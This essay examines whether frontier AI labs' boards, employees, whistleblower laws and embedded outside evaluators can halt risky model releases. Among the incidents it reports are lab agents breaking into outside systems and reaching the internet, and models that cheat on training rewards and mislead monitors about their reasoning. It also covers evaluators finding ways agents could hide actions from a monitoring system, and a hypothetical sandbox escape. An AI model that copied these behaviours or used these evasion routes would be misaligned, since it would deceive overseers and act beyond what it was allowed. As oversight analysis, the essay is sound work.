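OpenAI ended that run and said it would not resume training the model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in August, and OpenAI had just discovered that its own safety case wrongly assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that "we" decided on the pause.

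The pause was also short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, no more than about eleven days after the incident. It had first used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences and fixed the flaws they found. It announced the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had said the pause would last only until it had closed the gap and tested its defences further, so its shortness doesn't necessarily make it weak. But for three weeks anyone relying on OpenAI's public announcements would have thought training was still on hold. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

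How much the pause hurt OpenAI is hard to estimate. The company lost a model it had already spent computing power on, and some time against its rivals. But Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had strained OpenAI's computing power so much that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. If it could use some of the idle training capacity to serve customers, the pause would have hurt it less than it seems.

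### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a stop that followed concerns from employees. On 28 September, OpenAI said it was delaying the model because of security concerns its researchers had raised (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that ability against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

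The delay was inconvenient for OpenAI because its annual developer conference was the next day and Altman was giving the main speech. The timing also had an advantage, because AI executives were meeting Donald Trump that same day, while their companies were under pressure to show that they could control their models. Both events could have affected the announcement, but we can't tell from them who made the decision.

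If Altman had wanted to release the model and the researchers changed his mind, then informing him worked. If Jain or the Safety and Security Committee refused to let him release it, this would be the best example so far of a safeguard stopping the head of a lab. If he agreed from the start, the episode is little evidence of how well OpenAI could restrain him. Jain's statement is compatible with all three, but a serious fight over this model is less likely because Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown at the time.

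OpenAI had released a stronger model, Astra 6.2, by late November, about two months after the decision. The release would be appropriate if the researchers had fixed the behaviour by then, but it could also have happened because OpenAI lowered its standard for release.

### Anthropic's pauses

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run with outside organisations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had recently discovered that its own models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, so it had much the same reason to stop as OpenAI. There was no open dispute beforehand, and it is unclear whether Amodei, a safety team or the board gave the order.

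The person behind the November postponement is easier to identify, because Amodei announced it himself. The founders' voting majority made it easier for him to be cautious, but it was still his choice. No rule clearly required him to wait rather than start pretraining in November as planned.

### Was anyone overruled?

The record partly supports the suspicion that labs stop only when their managers want to. All six decisions in the table appear to have come from inside the companies, and there is no public sign that any chief executive resisted. Only one board has openly tried to act against the head of a frontier lab. The attempt lasted five days, and most of the directors who made it lost their seats.

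But "management" covers a lot of people. The same announcement could result from a chief executive deciding to pause, a safety team insisting on it or a committee ordering it. Because OpenAI habitually writes as "we", readers can't tell which of these happened. No board or committee is publicly known to have made a frontier lab's chief executive accept a lasting stop against his will, though it may have happened without becoming public.

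The August and September pauses also followed incidents that the companies could not easily ignore. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems before the August pause, and one had reached the internet before the September pause. The Astra slowdown in August, the hold on GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's November delay are more encouraging, because the companies acted on a test result or a worry before the model had done known harm outside the company. The leader also had the most freedom to decide otherwise in these cases, which makes it more frustrating that OpenAI has disclosed so little about the Astra slowdown and the GPT-6.1 hold.

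### Checks that work before a conflict

A defender of these safeguards could reply that a good check seldom leads to an open fight. A chief executive who expects the safety committee to reject a model will wait to propose its release until his staff have improved it, and the public will see a later launch but no veto. By this reasoning, the boards and committees may have prevented many bad decisions that nobody outside the labs has heard of.

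This argument is reasonable, and the absence of vetoes does not show that the checks are useless. But a committee that approves everything also records no vetoes, so supporting the argument would require signs that a leader changed his plans because he expected an objection. The alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it are a possible example, since everyone knew about them in advance. The delay of GPT-6.1 may be another.

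Quiet influence also depends on what the leader expects to happen if he ignores it. Suppose he values releasing a model on time at 2, in invented units, and keeping his job at 10. He holds back if he thinks the chance of losing his job over the release is above 20%. Before November 2023, Altman might have thought that directors who dismissed him could keep him out. Since then he has had good reason to think that less likely, so the board's power to dismiss him should worry him less, even though the board formally still has it.

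The power to halt a single release may hold up better than the power to remove a chief executive. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had to persuade employees to accept the loss of a leader they knew while a share sale was at stake. A committee that delays a model for six weeks asks much less of them. Few people would resign over the delay, and there would be no ousted leader for a rival to hire, as Microsoft hired Altman. The failure of 2023 is therefore weaker evidence against OpenAI's present committee than it first appears, although the committee has not yet shown publicly that it could win a dispute with Altman.

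OpenAI could supply better evidence without revealing technical secrets. The committee could, for instance, publish each year how many releases it had examined, how many it had delayed or changed, and how many of those management had wanted to go ahead with. A few cases in which the committee overruled management would be better evidence than statements about a high bar. If there were none for several years, the committee would at least have to explain whether management had always been right or whether the committee had stopped questioning its decisions.

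Any such committee would still rely on the staff, because it can halt only the models it has heard are dangerous. It usually has to hear that from people whose jobs and shares depend on the company. In 2023 employees complained about Altman and then, within days, made it impossible for the board to keep him out. In September 2026 researchers voiced the concerns that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1.

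## What happens when employees object?

The researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra had direct experience of the model, which directors and regulators usually lack. Labs work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future ones months ahead, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If a lab never releases a model, as with the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, the lab's staff may be the only people who can raise the alarm.

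Staff are also hard to replace. In July 2026, half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees described poor morale that was contributing to delayed model releases, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argues that public criticism works on AI companies partly because they fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. A chief executive therefore has a reason to listen to his researchers even though they can't outvote him.

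### Arguing inside the company

An employee who objects internally can use confidential evidence that he couldn't share outside the company. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 suggests that such objections can work. But objecting can also end badly for the employee, and outsiders may never learn why.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the discrimination. The paper points out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will draw their own conclusions from it.

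### Signing a letter

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,100 signatories at launch, and KEYT later put the number at nearly 1,400. The signatories asked the US government to regulate AI and slow its pace. A company can more easily ignore or punish one critic than several hundred, so a joint letter gives each signatory some protection.

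Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Their endorsements were welcome but required little of them, because the signatories wanted governments to slow everyone down, and the companies had to give up nothing until that happened. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI employees threatened to quit in a letter that helped restore Altman within days.

The employees may still have influenced their leaders' thinking. In a later letter, described in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI safety researcher Jasmine Wang and two colleagues say that Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up. Two months after the July letter, Amodei used the word in the title of his essay. OpenAI had dismissed Wang by early October.

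### Resigning

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He accused the labs of "gambling with our lives" and called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

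That is rare testimony about what leaders say when no interviewer is present, and it supports the view that their public warnings are sincere. But Coxon named nobody, and KEYT describes him as relatively junior, so it is hard to know how many executives he had heard.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He kept his job, which shows that a senior employee at Anthropic can say something alarming and stay. But this was a fairly easy test of the company's tolerance, because Hubinger shared an opinion rather than a secret and Amodei's own estimate of the danger is at least as high.

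Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned. He gave reasons other than the resignation, and the essay is so long that he had probably started it earlier, so the resignation may have affected its timing more than its content.

A resignation is more useful if the person explains it. When Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Jan Leike was more specific when he left OpenAI in 2024. He said his safety team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total (Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). A director could check that complaint against the company's records.

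Resignations also leave fewer critics inside. Suppose 20% of a lab's staff are seriously worried, 30% of them leave each year compared with 10% of everyone else, and the lab hires no replacements. After three years, only about 10% of the remaining staff would be worried. The chief executive would hear fewer objections even if the danger had grown.

### Talking to journalists

On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources described unreleased models that cheat to earn rewards in training and give misleading explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders wanted to keep future models for internal use only and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones, though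 some thought the problems could be fixed.

Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety and had become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. This is compatible with Coxon's claim that executives are privately afraid, because a chief executive can fear AI in general and still underestimate the problems with the model his own staff are testing, especially if bad news reaches him late.

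Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they may be a small and unusually worried part of the workforce. Because they are anonymous, nobody outside Axios can question them or tell how many held each view. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. Speaking publicly would make their claims easier to check, but the employees would lose their anonymity.

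Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next model, but the Axios article may not have prompted this. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, summarizing that article, reports that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, which may have been the same decision.

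### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three wanted staff to remain able to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers, which can reveal a plan to cheat. Over the summer, some AI company employees had discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less.

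The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni shared it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had OpenAI's permission when he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

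Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood's outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He had argued internally that METR might not get enough access. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak talked to him through OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

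On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

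| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way and used unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
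| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI said publicly that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals and that it did not object to Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong.

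On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied being The Information's source, and Greenblatt also denied leaking anything to it. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside safety groups. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with these recommendations.

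OpenAI has not said what information the three researchers mishandled, who received it or whether any of it reached a journalist. The research leaders didn't say in their statement whether Altman or the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the dismissals. The researchers say they never got a written explanation. Because they used disappearing messages, OpenAI can't read the missing chats and the researchers can't use them to clear themselves.

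Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, since they were weak and differed for each person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time. But a single leak investigation could have uncovered different conduct by each of them and led to dismissals at the same time. Researchers who work closely with outsiders also have more chances to break confidentiality rules, so even a lab that enforced its rules fairly might dismiss outspoken safety researchers more often than other staff.

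OpenAI's privacy argument is a reasonable justification for withholding details from the public, but a less convincing one for giving the researchers nothing in writing, because they already knew the secrets they had supposedly mishandled. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but OpenAI holds most of the records that could settle it.

In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner's side of the story is that OpenAI had earlier given him an official warning for sharing with the board a memo about the company's security, and that it questioned him about his team's loyalty before dismissing him (thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*).

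The dismissals could frighten other employees, whatever OpenAI intended. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case as an excuse to stop working with METR. That had not happened by late October, when OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with evaluators from METR and Redwood inside the company.

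### Telling a leak from dissent

Judging the dismissals fairly requires knowing which rule an employee broke, whether it was clear at the time and how the company treated others who broke it. The researchers' case would be stronger if many OpenAI employees used Signal for work and only these three lost their jobs, and weaker if OpenAI had dismissed people with no record of dissent for the same conduct.

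Clear rules would prevent some of these disputes. Korbak wants companies to write them for staff who deal with outside evaluators. Anthropic has partly done this by telling employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture. But the three OpenAI researchers were worried about architectures, and under a rule like Anthropic's, an employee with the same worry could tell METR that he was concerned but couldn't show it the evidence.

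Someone with access to the secrets therefore has to judge such a case, and neither managers nor the dismissed employees are neutral. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could do this because it has formal authority over safety decisions and has received the letter, but it depends on management for much of its information. A court can make both sides produce records, though a lawsuit may take years. A lab and its staff could also agree in advance on an outside reviewer, such as a retired judge, who would examine the confidential evidence and publish only whether the employee had broken an existing rule and whether the lab had applied it evenly.

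### What the law protects

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, protects some employees who report dangers. Every employee of a company it covers can report a violation of SB 53. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a smaller group of "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear exactly who belongs to this group, and it may exclude an engineer who notices a danger outside his own job.

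The law forbids retaliation against covered employees for reporting, and contracts that prevent them from doing so. According to the text on FindLaw, they need reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or METR, so Korbak and Balesni's conversations with METR probably wouldn't have qualified. Their internal warnings might have, if they met the law's other conditions.

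SB 53 also sets a high threshold for danger. Sayidali and colleagues write that it covers a safety warning only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amodei said that the Hugging Face attack did little economic damage. This part of the law might not have covered an employee who had reported the strange traffic in May as a serious security problem but not a potential catastrophe.

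The California Legislature required large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and it allowed courts to award legal fees to employees who win their cases. But it removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to a legislative analysis. Tech Policy Press criticised the bill for lacking a proper time limit for claims and a full set of remedies.

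Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by covering contractors and former employees, and by protecting warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if nobody had broken a law. Grassley asked for the Senate's unanimous consent to pass it quickly in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Even under a better law, employees who sued would still have to address the lab's motive, because a lab that wanted to punish a critic could look for a real but minor breach of policy and give that as its reason.

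### Who speaks up, and at what cost

Many people keep quiet at work even when much less is at stake. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Unlike them, someone who warns about a dangerous model may have no suspected crime to report.

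AI researchers can usually find another job more easily than most whistleblowers, but they may have more money to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and said it had cancelled such terms for all current and former employees, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Equity can discourage criticism even without such a contract or any retaliation. If an employee owns $5 million of shares and his warning lowers the price by 10%, he loses $500,000.

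Shared ownership can also lead staff to defend a chief executive, and may have done so when OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman. Transformer reported that Kokotajlo, Leike, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe, all known for their concerns about AI safety, appeared not to have signed it. By May 2024, none of the four still worked at OpenAI.

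## What can outside evaluators see, and what can they stop?

Employees who object to a release may lose their jobs or lower the value of their shares. Outside evaluators usually have neither at stake, so they can criticise a lab more freely. But they see only what the lab agrees to show them, and a lab that dislikes their conclusions may not invite them back.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited time, access to a model and information about it, which makes their tests less rigorous. Labs have also controlled what evaluators could disclose. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should regard that work as an audit or as meaningful oversight. METR (2025) disclosed that in October 2025 it still needed OpenAI's approval to publish a post about OpenAI's safety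 tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model.

Embedded evaluators should escape some of these limits. In September 2026 Amodei said they should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

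### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

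Architecture is probably the most important exclusion for safety because a new design could make bad behaviour harder to see, which is what worried the researchers OpenAI dismissed. METR can test how a finished model behaves, but it may struggle to judge whether the next design carries that risk.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR could write, for example, that removing a paragraph made the danger look smaller than it was. This is a big improvement on needing Anthropic's permission to publish.

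Anthropic chose METR to evaluate its Claude models. Anthropic's evaluators must be independent and may not, for instance, own its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR takes no compensation for risk assessments and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Anthropic therefore can't threaten METR's salaries, but METR accepts free use of the labs' models, and Anthropic could hurt it by withdrawing that access.

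Other evaluators get less freedom than METR, which is alone in the highest of three tiers Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, but those in the lowest investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, even if Anthropic doesn't intend that.

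METR can't delay an Anthropic release it objects to, but it can argue with the company's staff and publish its objection. Argument sometimes works. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the updated review. But correcting a report is much easier for a lab than postponing a model, so this is only modest evidence that METR could change a release. METR might have more influence if it took a serious finding to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can replace most of the directors.

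### OpenAI's pilot and its four assessors

OpenAI began with a smaller experiment. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort and on computers that never left the premises. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to act with the full permissions of the people using it.

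OpenAI received the full 61-page report from the evaluators, METR and Redwood, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers therefore can't tell how much is missing. The evaluators had agreed to these terms but said they expected more transparency in future.

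The exercise was still useful because it exposed faults that OpenAI could then fix. Outsiders evidently notice things that a lab's own engineers miss, since a METR employee had also found several new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March.

Outside evaluators need time as well as access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually had six. It had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said had considerably worse judgement than human researchers. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters report, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report, though the researchers said their main conclusions remained.

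On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI can withhold some material |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only one run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
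| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI chose all four. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, points out that in many cases the company also approves each member of the team and decides which staff they may interview. Who pays is less clear. METR takes no payment, but Stan Ventures, a marketing firm summarising OpenAI's general policy, reports that assessors receive either funding or subsidised computing, regardless of their conclusions. That may not be true of the November agreements.

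Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so, and readers can then see that something is missing, though perhaps not what.

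These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which would be one of the most useful things an outsider could do.

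OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. If they do, the first agreements will look more like a cautious start than a broken promise. So far, Anthropic has kept its promise much more fully than OpenAI, but neither company lets its evaluators stop anything.

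### Why banks listen to their supervisors

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison leaves out three things that make bank supervision work: pay that the bank can't cut off, known steps for escalation, and the power to act.

The state or an industry levy funds bank supervisors, and a bank can't stop paying the levy because it dislikes a finding. METR is almost as financially independent, since it takes no money from the labs it assesses. But a lab can decide not to renew an evaluator's access, whereas a bank can't expel its supervisor.

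The supervisor can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows this sequence in advance. Suppose fixing a fault would cost a bank $10 million, and an order would cost it $200 million. A bank that cared only about money would fix the fault after a warning if it thought the chance of an order was above 5%. Supervisors can therefore get most of what they want from mild measures, as long as banks believe they would use harsher ones. METR can ask, warn and publish, and a bad report might drive away a lab's customers or recruits. If the lab accepts those losses, METR has no stronger measure to use.

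A bank supervisor's strongest powers are to freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital. No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has similar powers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge cases in which oversight failed. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, Andersen approved its accounts, and both firms collapsed. (The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's criminal conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.) Payment doesn't always corrupt an auditor's judgement, since almost every large company pays its auditor and most don't turn out to be frauds. The danger is greater when the auditor hopes for a much larger reward from the same client. Goodfire could be tempted in this way, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion. But Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

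The American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of the 737 MAX itself, and two crashes killed 346 people. The regulator had the power to ground the plane all along but did so only after the second crash. That power was of little use while the regulator relied on Boeing's staff to tell it what was wrong. OpenAI's evaluators could have the same problem even if they gained a veto, because OpenAI decides what most of them see.

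The Swiss supervisor FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse. It expressed concerns for years and used many of those powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor may well hesitate to take a step that could cause the panic it wants to prevent. An evaluator whose only power was to close a lab would probably hesitate too, so the power to delay one release by two weeks might be more useful.

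Banks are easier to supervise than AI labs. A supervisor can compare a bank's capital with its lending, but no comparable number exists for how safe a model is. A capable model might also read the inspector's checklist and plan around it. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that their examples only illustrate principles and can't establish that these would work for AI. They do find an encouraging precedent in New York's banks, which supervised one another through a clearing house before the United States had a central bank. The clearing house examined members when rumours spread and could expel those that failed. Labs could likewise begin with a contract, and legislation could follow later.

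### Three measures for a lab

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may benefit if labs adopt the measures. No lab has tried the full proposal.

The first measure is to name an owner for each consequential decision. Before acting, the lab would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. Afterwards it would add what happened. The record would cover releases and earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. A supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary with the owner's name. The names of people who objected would stay confidential so junior staff could speak up safely.

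The second is a supervisor inside the lab with an employee's access and the power to stop a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox, the closed environment where a lab tests them. The supervisor would take a concern first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. All participating labs would pay into one fund, so that no lab paid its own supervisor.

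The third is a pair of published clocks. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team needs to finish a review whose contents it settled before starting. The lab would also announce which checks it must complete before its next major step. Rosenbacke and colleagues want people to notice if checking falls further and further behind building, though they don't claim that checking must always be faster.

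A lab could start on its own by publishing who holds each power, keeping the records and reporting both clocks. The stop authority would need a contract and eventually a law.

### An imagined release

A hypothetical lab starts training a model on 1 January and has it ready on 1 May, so its time to build is 120 days. The independent team will review the model by answering 20 questions it has already published. Lind, the lab's head of products, is the named owner of the release and wants to launch on 15 May.

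On 5 May, a tester finds that agents escaped from their sandbox in three of 200 runs. Lind thinks the test was faulty. She has to record the tester's objection and her answer before she decides. If she overrules the tester, the public summary will name her as the person who did so.

The supervisor finds her answer weak and takes the matter to the head of research, who has five days to reply and supports Lind. He then takes it to the board, which has another five days and also supports Lind. On 15 May the supervisor stops the release because the model is above the capability level in the contract. The lab appeals, but the independent body extends the stop until the review is over. Engineers find and close a gap in the sandbox, and the team finishes its review on 30 June. The time to check is 60 days.

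Under Anthropic's present agreement, METR could have objected just as strongly and published its reasons, but Lind could still have launched on 15 May. Under OpenAI's November terms, METR might never have seen the three runs, because its assessment covers only one training run.

The supervisor could also have been wrong. If the test was faulty, he delayed a safe model by more than six weeks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement but not replace a lab's own safety processes, because internal teams know their systems well. This knowledge is a good reason to give the lab a quick appeal and make the supervisor explain each stop, but a weaker reason to leave the final decision with Lind, who may know the model well but also wants to launch it.

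The clocks become more informative over several generations. Suppose the lab later builds a model every 80 days, while its one review team needs 100 days to check each. The team finishes reviewing the first model 100 days after that model is ready, the second 120 days after, and the fourth 160 days after, falling another 20 days behind each time. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog of unresolved questions "review debt". If the lab had to finish each review before training the next model, each generation would take 180 days instead of 80, so its managers would have a strong reason to look for a way around the rule.

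### How the proposal could fail

The easiest way for a lab to make the gap between building and checking look smaller would be to make the review less thorough. If the five hardest of the 20 questions took half of the 60-day review, dropping them would cut it to 30 days, and the lab could present this as progress. A lab would also have reason to start the build clock early, perhaps by counting months of preparation, because building would then look slower. Rosenbacke and colleagues also worry that a lab would start the clock late, but that would make the gap look larger.

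They suggest that the supervisor should keep the clocks and the raw logs, and publish any change in how it counts. This would help, but a lab that begins alone has no supervisor yet and must keep its own clocks. That will make the early figures the least reliable, so outsiders should probably pay more attention to the list of unanswered questions than to the number of days.

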